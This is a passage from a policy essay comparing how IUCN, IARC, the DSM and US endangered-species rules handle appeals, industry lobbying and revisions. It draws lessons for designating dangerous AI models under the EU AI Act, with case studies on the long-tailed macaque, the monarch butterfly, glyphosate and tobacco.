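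It concluded that there was adequate evidence for Endangered, but that the assessment was badly organised and its language too emotional, citing words such as "insidious" and "ominous". The assessors had eight months to submit a new assessment, with a table of evidence from each region, an account of how they had gathered expert opinion, and the range of plausible categories. If they missed the deadline or the new version failed review, the macaque would return to its previous category. In the meantime it stayed Endangered, with a note that the listing was under petition.

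IUCN published the new assessment on 10 October 2025. It kept the macaque listed as Endangered and estimated that the population had declined by 50–70% over the past three generations, or thirty years. According to Aarhus University, where lead assessor Malene Friis Hansen works, the new listing is based on a decline that has already happened, while the 2022 listing was based on a predicted one. The Standards and Petitions Committee reviewed and approved the new assessment.

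Hank Jenkins had separately alleged conflicts of interest among the 2022 assessors. IUCN also announced that an internal investigation had found no breach of its conflict-of-interest policy. One of the 18 assessors, Lisa Jones-Engel, is a primatologist who works with the animal rights group PETA, which has asked the US government to protect the species. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a tie should exclude an assessor. Hansen had also led the 2022 assessment, so NABR did not get the new team it had asked for, though the committee's review partly made up for this.

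NABR has not accepted the result. Its *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps for accurate reassessment* (2025) cites an article in the *American Journal of Primatology* that calls work used by IUCN "flawed" and says the work seriously underestimates the number of macaques. The objection deserves an answer, but it doesn't directly refute the listing, which is based on the macaque's rate of decline. A population can be larger than estimated and still have halved. But if the assessors used the same flawed method to estimate the decline, that estimate could also be wrong.

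### The monarch butterfly

Another petition did change a category, though the petitioner got only part of what he wanted. In July 2022, IUCN listed the migratory monarch butterfly of North America as Endangered, based on counts at its winter colonies since the 1990s. In *I am officially challenging the IUCN listing of North American monarchs*, the ecologist Andy Davis (2023) argues that the assessors had fitted a straight line to the counts for the whole period, although the colonies had been roughly stable for the past ten years. He filed a petition in January 2023, after four weeks of talks and an afternoon of argument among monarch scientists over video failed to settle the matter.

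In September the committee ruled that the monarch should be Vulnerable, after doing its own statistical analysis without any new data, according to Bittel's *Monarch butterflies aren't endangered, reversing recent decision* (2023). Anna Walker, who had led the original assessment, said that its models had been "too precautionary" and that models in which the decline had slowed were more plausible. Davis had asked for Least Concern and was disappointed. Karen Oberhauser, another of the original assessors, said that few scientists would dispute either analysis and that the monarch was "on the cusp" between the two categories, according to Texas Butterfly Ranch's *IUCN revises listing of monarch butterfly from endangered to vulnerable* (2023).

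IUCN had announced the Endangered listing with a press release and quotes from five experts. It issued no press release for the ruling because, a member of its butterfly group explained, the list itself would not change until December. That was reasonable, but classification bodies should publicize corrections as widely as the original mistakes.

The two cases show why an appeal body should judge the reasoning and the category separately. The macaque assessors made real errors, but the macaque stayed in the same category after the committee corrected them. The monarch assessors' choice of model was defensible, but the butterfly was placed one level lower under a better model. If the committee could only have upheld or rejected the macaque assessment as a whole, it might have excused the errors or removed a justified warning.

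### Challenging an AI designation

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives providers a narrower right of challenge. When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The provider has to demonstrate this, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model counts as a model with systemic risk.

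If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

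Davis's petition would probably have failed under these rules, because he challenged the interpretation of old data. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence can go to the EU's General Court. But its judges mostly look for legal mistakes and obvious errors, and tend to leave complex scientific questions to the Commission. The provider might therefore never get a second scientific opinion like the one IUCN's committee gave on the monarch. The Commission could provide one by asking members of its Scientific Panel who had not worked on the case to review it.

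Only the provider can use Article 52, whereas anyone can petition IUCN. A company will appeal when its model's rating is too high but has little reason to when the rating is too low, so if only companies can appeal, nearly all corrections will lower ratings. An AI authority should also accept petitions from outside researchers who have evidence that a model is more dangerous than its rating suggests.

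Such petitioners would benefit from knowing when the experts had disagreed. The AI Act does not require the Scientific Panel to publish dissent, but the panel may add any relevant information to a qualified alert, so it could include a minority view.

The International AI Safety Report describes its experts' disagreements in the text. In the January 2025 edition, they still disagreed on both minor and major questions. For example, some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This works well for a report that doesn't classify anything, but a panel that classifies models would still have to choose a category after describing its disagreement.

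Setting a risk tolerance in advance, as the Red List does, would also prevent some disputes. Suppose a trial finds that a model probably helps novices plan a biological attack, but with less than the usual 95% confidence. The developer could report "no significant effect", as the Cambodian researchers did when they called their macaques stable. If the authority had already said it would act on less certainty, the developer could not present that result as proof of safety.

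### Who pays for the delay?

The macaque kept its Endangered label for the 28 months between NABR's draft petition and the new assessment. If the label had been wrong, it would have harmed the laboratories, although its legal effect in the United States would have been small because the US government has twice refused to protect the species under the Endangered Species Act, according to Species Unite's *US government rejects endangered species protection for long-tailed macaques*. Suspending a correct label would have harmed the monkeys instead.

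The choice is similar for AI, but the stakes are higher. If a "dangerous" label stays in force during an appeal and turns out to be wrong, the company loses sales and its customers wait for a useful product. If the authority suspends a label that turns out to be right, the public is exposed to the danger until the appeal is decided. The company could also do something irreversible in that time, such as publishing the model's files for anyone to download.

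The label should therefore stay in force during an appeal, with a public note that the company disputes it. Suspending the label would also give the company a reason to drag the case out. While the label stays, the company will want a quick decision, but the authority may be in no hurry. A wrongly labelled model could be obsolete before a thirteen-month procedure ended, so the authority needs a deadline of weeks for urgent cases.

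IUCN threatened to withdraw the macaque listing if the assessors missed their deadline. That is a reasonable penalty for a list with no legal force of its own. An AI authority should not copy it, because a dangerous model would lose its safeguards whenever an official was late. If the authority misses a deadline, the case should pass to different experts, and the safeguards should stay in place until they decide.

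## What happens when a label threatens an industry?

The laboratories' lobby fought the macaque listing even though the listing had little legal force in the United States. Companies fight harder when a label brings legal duties, lawsuits or a ban. Besides filing an official appeal, they can lobby the government that gives the label its force, pay for rival research, or pressure the experts.

### How labels acquire force

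IARC's findings bind a company only where a government has decided to rely on them, as California did in Proposition 65. State officials must list any substance that IARC has found to cause cancer in humans or laboratory animals, without reassessing the evidence. A year after the listing, any business with at least ten employees has to warn people before exposing them to the substance. Courts can fine a business up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and a private citizen who brings a successful case keeps a quarter of the penalty.

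A business does not have to give a warning if it can show that exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The law therefore starts with IARC's hazard finding, and risk matters only afterwards, when the business has the burden of proof.

The European Union classifies chemicals itself instead of adopting IARC's classifications, and it attaches heavier consequences to the results. Besides the rules on "substances of very high concern", Doe and colleagues mention a "cut-off" for pesticides. Under this rule, the EU generally refuses to approve an active ingredient that it classes as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless people's exposure to it is negligible. The classification can therefore determine whether a company can sell a pesticide in Europe.

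### The wall between science and cost

The US Endangered Species Act also attaches duties to a label, but it is meant to keep the cost of those duties out of the labeling decision. Officials must decide whether a species is endangered or threatened "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available (Federal Register, 2025). "Commercial" data here means trade data, such as how many animals hunters sell, not the cost of protection. Officials must list a fish that is in danger of extinction even if listing it would stop a billion-dollar dam.

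Officials weigh cost later, when they designate critical habitat, the areas a species needs in order to recover. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can also exempt a project even if it might wipe out a species. Congress created the committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter.

This order is sensible because the public can learn which species are in danger without wondering whether someone changed the answer to save money, and a government that decides a dam matters more than a fish has to do so openly.

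This separation works only if officials respect it, and in the 2000s Julie MacDonald, a deputy assistant secretary at the Interior Department, did not. She had a degree in civil engineering and no training in biology. In March 2007 the department's inspector general reported that she had edited and reshaped the work of government biologists and passed internal documents to outside groups that opposed species protections. The director of the Fish and Wildlife Service told investigators that MacDonald had wanted to cut the estimated nesting range of the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small bird, from 2.1 miles to 1.8, which would have kept the range out of the part of California where her husband's family had a ranch.

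MacDonald resigned that spring. The Fish and Wildlife Service then reviewed eight decisions she had been involved in and concluded that seven needed revising. In a second report, in December 2008, the inspector general examined 20 decisions and found that she had potentially affected 13.

MacDonald could not legally argue that a species was too expensive to protect, but she could dispute the biology. A rule against considering cost may therefore shift some of the pressure onto the scientific findings, where it is harder to see. Publishing the biologists' original findings beside the final decision would make any changes to them easier to spot.

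### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed deleting the words "without reference to possible economic or other impacts of such determination" from the regulations that tell officials how to make listing decisions under the Endangered Species Act. The two agencies that run the programme argue that the deletion would bring the regulations closer to the Act, which requires listing decisions to be based "solely" on the best available scientific and commercial data. The first Trump administration made the same deletion in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed it in 2024.

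The Act would still forbid officials from basing a listing decision on cost. But without the phrase, they could publish a cost estimate alongside a proposed listing, and an official who reads that protecting a salamander will cost $2 billion may start to see weaknesses in the population data. Removing the phrase would be a smaller change than repealing the ban, but it would make the ban easier to get around.

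The rules that the administration completed in July 2026 change what happens after a species is listed, but not the listing decision itself. *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes two of them.

The first ended the "blanket rule", under which a species listed as threatened automatically got most of the protections of an endangered one. For any species listed as threatened after 20 August 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service must write a separate rule and consider its economic impact. The Service intends to issue each rule together with the listing but is not required to, so a species could be listed as threatened without the protections its rule would provide.

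Under the second rule, the Service must now leave an area out of a species' critical habitat if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026), a third rule removed the definition of "harm", effective 14 September, so damaging a listed animal's habitat no longer counts by itself as a prohibited act.

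The government's case is partly about incentives. Under the blanket rule, a landowner who helped a species improve from endangered to threatened faced the same restrictions as before. Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which sued over the rule, told the Associated Press that the new approach lets officials "better reward progress". That is a fair point, and custom rules could suit some species better. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) makes two weaker arguments. It attributes the blanket rule to the Biden administration, but the rule dates from 1975 for animals and 1977 for plants. It also presents the fact that nearly 97% of species ever listed are still listed as a failure. That measure would count a species as a failure even if protection had saved it from extinction, as long as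 it was still rare.

The wall also doesn't make officials list species. An official who may not reject a species because of the cost of listing it can achieve much the same result by never deciding. By mid-July 2026 the government had listed no species in Trump's second term, compared with more than 20 in his first term and about 60 under Biden, according to ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026). About 30 species, including the monarch butterfly, were waiting for a decision on whether they were threatened.

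### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in the original Roundup, which Monsanto began selling in the 1970s. In March 2015 an IARC Working Group put it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". The group graded the human evidence as limited, based on some studies of farm workers that had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. It graded the animal evidence as sufficient and the mechanistic evidence as strong.

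Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Agencies in Canada, Australia and Japan have reached similar conclusions.

The common explanation, that IARC judges hazard and regulators judge risk, accounts for only part of this disagreement. It was right for aspartame, but here EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. The agencies differed in three other ways.

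IARC considered studies of both pure glyphosate and the mixtures farmers spray, which contain added chemicals that help glyphosate stick to leaves and get inside them. EFSA and the EPA judged glyphosate alone. EFSA thought the added chemicals in some mixtures might damage DNA, and said this distinction "mainly explains" its disagreement with IARC, according to Food Safety News (2015). But IARC also found strong mechanistic evidence for pure glyphosate, as Mother Jones (2016) reported, so the mixtures can't account for the whole disagreement.

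The agencies also reviewed different studies. IARC accepts only evidence that outsiders can check, while regulators receive full reports of companies' unpublished tests. The EPA used 15 animal cancer studies and counted eight in IARC's review, according to a passage quoted on the website of Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. The EPA calls its own evaluation "more robust" for this reason.

More studies make an evaluation more robust only if they are good ones, and the studies regulators used gave very different results from those IARC used. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, American and European regulators relied mostly on companies' own tests for genetic damage, and about 1% of those were positive. Charles Benbrook, an economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, counted positive results in about 70% of the tests IARC used.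 Companies may have designed their tests to find nothing, journals may have preferred to publish alarming results, or both.

Finally, the agencies weighed the same evidence differently. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a comparison by scientists who worked on the EU assessment, reports that both had the same studies of people. IARC found a believable link that it could not confirm, while the EU assessors found the results too contradictory to count even as "limited" evidence. IARC also gave weight to rising tumour rates in one sex in some rat and mouse studies. The EU assessors dismissed these increases because they were inconsistent across studies and appeared only at extremely high doses.

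The practical conclusion depends most on exposure. The EPA estimated how much glyphosate people encounter and found no "risks of concern". In 2016 an expert committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. The risk from eating bread with traces of glyphosate is a separate question from the risk from spraying it every week for twenty years, and IARC's evidence came mostly from people who sprayed it.

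Neither side has clearly won the scientific argument. In late 2017 the Agricultural Health Study, which follows about 54,000 American pesticide users, reported no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis that pooled the most heavily exposed people from several studies, including that one, found a 41% higher risk. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not adequately supported its finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA withdrew the decision that contained the finding but stood by the science. According to EFSA's glyphosate page, the European Commission asked its agencies in June 2025 to evaluate a new rat study. The regulators' answer is probably more useful to an ordinary consumer, but IARC's warning was reasonable for farm workers given the evidence in 2015.

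### Monsanto's campaign

People who sued Monsanto obtained thousands of its internal documents, which show that the company had prepared its response before IARC made its decision. A February 2015 plan included the aim to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. In an email that month, a Monsanto executive suggested that company staff could write a scientific paper and that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He said the company had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety this way. The journal retracted that review in late 2025, after regulators and other scientists had cited it for 25 years.

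Monsanto also drafted an article attacking IARC that *Forbes* published on its website in March 2015 under the name of an outside writer, Henry Miller. *Forbes* removed the article and ended its relationship with Miller after the *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Monsanto had drafted it.

Monsanto had sent an academic scientist to observe the Lyon meeting. Afterwards he said that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines, according to a *Le Monde* investigation published in English by Environmental Health News (2017). He asked the company not to name him in its public relations material, but offered to help it write statements.

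Monsanto's law firm then wrote to the Working Group's non-US members, asking for their drafts, comments and other files. Members complained, and IARC (2017) said it had been "compelled" to remind all parties not to intimidate scientists over their work for the agency. The members had received no fee for serving, and scientists who hear about such letters may decline future invitations.

Republicans on the science committee of the US House of Representatives took up the company's complaints. They asked IARC's director, Christopher Wild, to send a witness to a hearing and threatened to cut off American funding. That funding had totaled more than $48 million since 1985, according to a news report reposted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Wild declined to send a witness but invited the Republicans to Lyon, and IARC kept its classification.

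### What the critics said

Monsanto's campaign was dishonest, but it had some good arguments. The best one concerned the Agricultural Health Study. Aaron Blair, who chaired the Working Group, was one of the study's senior researchers and knew about newer results that showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. The group could not consider them because they were unpublished. The campaign site Genetic Literacy Project quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, who objected that people whose job is to assess evidence "should be able to do that before it’s published".

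In a briefing for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) replied that the group had already considered an earlier report from the same study, which also found no link, and had judged that other studies outweighed it. Monsanto's lawyers questioned Blair for almost four hours. When asked afterwards whether they had changed his opinion, he answered "No". But he also acknowledged that the new data would have affected IARC's analysis.

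The rule against unpublished results is right, because a group that accepts them from its chairman's files would have to accept them from a company's files too. It worked badly here because the new results weren't published until 30 months after the meeting. IARC could have scheduled a new evaluation then, which would have answered Eisen's complaint better than any statement.

A second criticism concerned Christopher Portier, an American statistician who attended the meeting as an invited specialist. Within weeks of IARC's announcement, he agreed to advise law firms suing Monsanto. He said under oath in 2017 that they had paid him about $160,000. Portier had also chaired the 2014 advisory group that recommended glyphosate for evaluation.

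IARC answered that it knew of no such contract at the time of the meeting. It had made Portier a non-voting specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental charity, and it had published that interest two months before the meeting. None of the 16 Working Group members reported undue influence. The advisory group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 agents. IARC's staff, not Portier, then chose glyphosate and four others for the meeting.

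These are good answers about the vote, but Portier also spoke at the meeting, and a persuasive speaker can affect a decision without voting. There is no evidence that he expected the lawyers' money at the time. Still, later payments make earlier advice look worse, so IARC's 2019 rule against such paid work for members was a sensible response.

Reuters compared a draft of the animal chapter, which it had got from Monsanto, with the published version. It found ten changes, all of which removed or softened conclusions that glyphosate had not caused tumours. IARC replied that most of the changes concerned one review article, co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which did not give enough detail for the Working Group to check. It said the group had therefore rewritten the text during the meeting, as groups always do. This is plausible, but IARC could not prove it by showing how the text had developed,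 because it keeps drafts confidential to protect members from interference. A short published list of major changes, with reasons but no names, would have answered the criticism and still protected the members.

### The label goes to court

IARC's finding soon had legal effects that IARC did not control. California listed glyphosate under Proposition 65 in July 2017. Farm groups and Monsanto sued, and in 2020 a federal judge blocked the warning that the listing required. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges reasoned that because most regulators disagreed with IARC, California would be forcing companies to spread a disputed message, violating their right to free speech. Glyphosate stayed on the list, but sellers did not have to warn anyone.

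Meanwhile, thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto for failing to warn them. In the first case to reach a verdict, in 2018, a jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which courts later cut to $20.5 million. In 2020, Bayer agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the pending claims.

John Durnell, who had used Roundup in Missouri for about 20 years, was one of those who kept going. A jury awarded him $1.25 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the judgment 7–2 on 25 June 2026. Hjelmaas explains the reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Federal pesticide law forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and a company may not change an approved label on its own. If Missouri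 could make Monsanto pay for leaving out the warning, it would in effect be requiring a different label.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. In her view, the federal requirement is the law's general ban on misleading labels, and the EPA's approval of a label does not prove that a company has complied with it. A Missouri jury could therefore enforce that ban without adding to it.

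The majority's ruling closes off the main argument in the Roundup cases. Jurors could once choose between IARC's view and the EPA's, but the EPA's now prevails on warnings. That makes sense if the EPA keeps up with the evidence, but if it doesn't, people who fall ill have lost one of the few ways to challenge the agency.

Bayer had offered a settlement before it won. Roughly 65,000 claims remained, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer’s $7.25B Roundup Settlement Gets Initial OK From Judge* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026) reported that in May Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, expressed "grave concerns" about whether a Missouri court could bind people in other states who had not yet developed cancer. The Missouri judge nevertheless approved the deal on 20 November. Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two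 decades, and average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, according to Lieb (2026), in *Bayer's $7.25 billion Roundup cancer settlement approved*. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

The finding therefore helped cost one company well over $15 billion, even though it imposed no legal requirements in most of the world. An industry is unlikely to treat such a finding as only information, even if the experts who issued it do.

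### Tobacco

The tobacco industry campaigned against IARC earlier, while the evidence was still coming in. In 1988 IARC began a study of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Drawing on industry documents and interviews, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reported in *The Lancet* in 2000 that Philip Morris feared the results would lead European governments to restrict smoking. It organised a joint campaign with other tobacco companies to commission competing research, influence press coverage and lobby governments. The IARC study cost about $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year, plus up to $4 million on research.

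IARC's passive smoking study compared 650 lung cancer patients with 1,542 other people in seven European countries. Non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, but the plausible range ran from 7% lower to 44% higher. The result agreed with earlier studies that had found a small increase, but the study was too small to confirm one alone. In March 1998, before IARC had published the results, a British newspaper announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer, and tobacco companies repeated the claim. They treated an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect, the same mistake as calling the Cambodian macaques "stable".

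In 2002 an IARC Working Group examined more than 50 studies and put passive smoking in Group 1. The tobacco industry's campaign did not stop the classification, but it did not need to, because governments could put off smoking bans while the science remained in doubt.

### Pressure on AI rules

AI companies are lobbying at an even earlier stage, while governments are still writing the criteria. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", as *Time* magazine revealed the following year. GPT-3 was one of its early language models. OpenAI objected to draft wording that could have put general-purpose systems in the AI Act's high-risk category, and the final Act does not treat them as high-risk by default. The argument was reasonable for GPT-3, which was weak by today's standards, but the category would also have covered its successors.

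In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral, a French AI company, had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The Act still imposed binding duties on makers of models above the compute threshold. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, so companies have good reason to keep lobbying about it.

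Much of the detail is in documents that legislators do not write. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the members of the committee drafting technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. In another report that year, with the German group LobbyControl, it found that the developers of large models had their own workshops with the people drafting the EU's code of practice. Both groups oppose the industry, and neither finding proves that companies got the wording they wanted. Standards committees also need engineers, most of whom work for companies. But a standard can set how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, and few outsiders will notice if it requires little effort.

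Companies can also refuse to take part. Meta declined to sign the finished code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties in the Act still apply to both companies, which is an advantage of putting them in law.

In the United States, some of the pressure comes through elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Legislators deciding whether to give a "dangerous" label legal force will know about such funds.

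None of these cases resembles the worst of what Monsanto did. There are no public records of an AI company ghostwriting papers against a classification body or demanding its experts' files. But AI companies have not faced a classification that would cost them much money, and similar conduct might not be public, since the glyphosate documents came out only because people sued.

No chemical company advertises that its product is in Group 1, but calling an AI model dangerous can make it sound powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse. The decision drew enormous press coverage, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its caution may have been sincere, but GPT-2 still became much more famous than a model of its ability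 usually does.

A company might welcome having its model labelled dangerous if the label requires nothing of it. The label should carry real duties, because a company that has to delay a release or pay for better security will not exaggerate its model's danger for long. A body that lets companies nominate their own models for the top category should still check that the evidence supports the claim, as it would if a company asked for a lower category.

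### Should a label trigger duties by itself?

Some labels bring duties automatically, as an EU classification does for chemicals and a threatened-species listing did under the blanket rule. Others, such as IARC's findings in most countries, only give information to someone else, who decides what to do.

The main argument for automatic duties is that a separate decision to impose them may never come. The Fish and Wildlife Service now has to write a separate rule for each threatened species, with no deadline, while companies argue for exceptions. Automatic duties also treat everyone alike, because a well-connected company cannot win a private exemption if no official can grant one.

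The case for deciding on a response separately is that a label rarely contains enough information to choose the right one. For example, Doe and colleagues worry about poorly studied substitutes for banned chemicals. Someone also has to weigh cost, and it is better for an elected or accountable official to do so in public than for a scientist to do so silently while grading a rat study. Experts who know that their vote for a label will close a factory may look for reasons to vote against it.

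Separating the scientific finding from the decision to regulate protects the experts less than its supporters hope. IARC recommends no regulations, but Monsanto attacked it anyway because courts and California were sure to use its finding. The separation does give the public two documents to compare, so if scientists call a model dangerous and a minister allows its release, everyone can see who made which decision.

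Whether a label on an AI system should trigger a duty automatically depends on how much the duty costs and how easily it can be reversed. Extra testing, incident reports and protection against theft cost a large developer fairly little, and the developer can stop if the label proves wrong. Such duties should follow automatically, as most of those attached to the EU's systemic-risk category already do. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is a much bigger step. A separate authority should decide whether to do so, under a short deadline, because the decision may depend on who would lose access and whether better safeguards would be enough.

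Under the new American rules, a threatened species can go unprotected until officials finish writing a rule for it. An AI model should instead be under temporary safeguards from the day it is designated dangerous, so that a developer who wants lighter ones has a reason to help the authority decide quickly.

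## How often must a classification be revised?

A designation can be correct when experts make it and wrong a few years later, so classification bodies revise their work. They revise the criteria, the guidance on applying them, and the category of a single item at very different speeds. IUCN changed its criteria when it raised the lowest threshold for decline from 20% to 30%. It changed its guidance when it told assessors to measure a species' occupied area on a grid of two-kilometre squares. It changed the category of a single item when it moved the monarch butterfly from Endangered to Vulnerable without changing the criteria.

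| What changes | IARC | DSM | Red List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Preamble, revised in 2006 and 2019 | New editions, plus single changes at any time | Unchanged since 2001 |
| Guidance | Instructions for authors | Text revisions in 2000 and 2022 | 16 updates since 2001 |
| A single item | When a new Working Group takes it up | Whenever a clinician sees the patient | About every ten years, in principle |

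### IARC's waiting list

IARC has no fixed schedule for re-evaluating an agent. Its meetings have room for only some of the candidates, so an advisory group meets about every five years to recommend which ones to prioritize. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*, by Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues (2024), lists the priorities for 2025 to 2029. The group had 28 members from 22 countries and considered more than 200 agents.

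About 120 entries got high priority. Slightly more than half of them had no previous IARC evaluation, including cannabis smoking, e-cigarettes, ultra-processed food, hair straighteners and the class of weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic. Obesity is also on the list, although a minority of the group objected that people are not exposed to it from outside. For agents that already had a category, the advisers asked whether the new studies could change that category under IARC's table of rules.

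IARC is unlikely to get through the list. It holds about three meetings a year, so it would have to evaluate eight agents at each one, but the 2024 talc meeting covered only two. The advisers pointed out that IARC had evaluated no pesticides since 2015 and no infectious agents since 2012, which left 19 high-priority recommendations waiting for pesticides and ten for infectious agents. The flame retardant TCPP was on the 2024 list and was classified two years later. Radio waves from mobile phones, which divided the Working Group when it evaluated them in 2011, are also on the list, but the advisers suggested evaluating them in the second half of the period. That would put at least sixteen years between the two evaluations.

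The list also includes agents for which the advisers thought another meeting would be pointless. Glyphosate was one of them, because the existing evidence did not seem to support a change of category. This judgment doesn't settle the dispute about glyphosate, but the advisers had looked at the newer studies and expected a new group to reach the same classification.

The advisers recommended that IARC consider prioritizing any agent for which "compelling evidence" of a cancer hazard appears during the five years.

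### Editions and proposals

The APA published versions of the DSM in 1952, 1968, 1980, 1987, 1994, 2000, 2013 and 2022. The gaps range from six to sixteen years, and a bad definition could stay in use that long unless the APA made an exception, as it did for homosexuality in 1973.

After DSM-5, the APA began to accept proposals at any time through its website. A proposal can add a diagnosis, delete one or change its criteria, and it must include evidence, for example that the change would make the diagnosis more valid or reliable. A steering committee screens it and can reject it or ask for more data. If the proposal looks promising, specialists in that group of disorders review the evidence and report back. The APA then posts the proposed change for public comment. The steering committee considers the comments and sends its recommendation to the APA's Assembly, which represents the members,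 and to the Board of Trustees for approval. Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual this way.

This procedure lets the APA correct one definition without reviewing several hundred others. But it creates a problem for researchers, who may recruit patients for years under a definition that changes halfway through.

### Late listings

A legal timetable may be a poor guide to how long a decision takes. The US Endangered Species Act gives officials roughly two years to go from a petition to a final listing. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald found in 2016 that species listed between 1974 and 2014 had waited a median of about twelve years. Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, who measured the wait somewhat differently, reported in 2022 that it had fallen to about three years in the 2010s. The Act also requires officials to review each listed species every five years.

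These delays occurred because officials had too little money and too many candidate species, and were sometimes reluctant to decide. They had a legal definition of "endangered" throughout. An AI authority with excellent thresholds but too few staff would face similar delays.

### Why the Red List keeps its criteria

IUCN adopted its criteria in 1994. Two years later, people at its world congress questioned whether the criteria worked for commercially fished species. After a review, IUCN published an amended version in 2001. It has not changed the categories, criteria or thresholds since.

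IUCN has kept the system usable by revising its guidance. Akçakaya and colleagues list some of the changes. In 2008 IUCN introduced a flag for Critically Endangered species that are probably already extinct. In 2010 it explained how to use climate models to project a decline, and it updated that advice in 2024. In 2022 it told assessors to stop listing a species as Near Threatened only because it depended on conservation work. That change could alter a species' category, so the criteria and the guidance are less separate than IUCN suggests.

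IUCN has two main reasons for leaving the criteria alone. First, stable criteria keep assessments comparable over time. If IUCN lowered the threshold for Vulnerable from a 30% decline to 25%, many more species would count as threatened even though their situation had not changed, which would obscure the real trend. Second, many countries now rely on the criteria. More than 100 have published national red lists, often using IUCN's criteria, and governments use such lists to decide which species to protect by law. A change to the criteria would therefore affect the national lists that use them and the legal protections based on those lists.

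For a major change, such as a new criterion or a different threshold, Akçakaya and colleagues set out six conditions:

1. The new measure needs both a causal explanation and a statistical link to extinction within 10 to 100 years.
2. Researchers must test that link against extinction risk itself and not against existing Red List categories. A measure that matched the categories perfectly would add nothing, and one that didn't might still be right.
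3. They must count both kinds of error. A rule that catches every species at risk may also catch a great many safe ones.
4. The change must either reduce uncertainty or move some species into a higher category. Since the highest category counts, a criterion that only ever gave lower ones would have no effect.
5. It must work, in principle, for most kinds of living thing, and assessors must be able to use it in practice for several groups of them.
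6. The level of risk that each category stands for must stay about the same, so that people can still follow the trend.

They know of no published proposal for a major change that meets all six criteria. This could be read as proof that the criteria are good or that they are nearly impossible to meet. The second reading has some merit, since the existing thresholds were chosen partly for convenience and might not meet the first criterion themselves. But a proposed change should have to meet a higher standard than the existing thresholds when a hundred countries would have to adjust to it.

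IUCN has also answered critics by publishing a second measure instead of changing the Red List criteria. The newer Green Status of Species measures how far a species is from full recovery, so a species that has vanished from much of its old range can be "Least Concern" on the Red List and "depleted" on the Green Status.

### Coffee comes down

In 1991 IARC put coffee in Group 2B because some studies had linked it to bladder cancer. In May 2016 a new Working Group reviewed more than 1,000 studies and moved it to Group 3, "not classifiable". The better studies showed no consistent link with bladder cancer, and smoking could explain some of the earlier results, since heavy coffee drinkers often smoked. The evidence also suggested that coffee does not cause several other cancers, including breast and prostate cancer.

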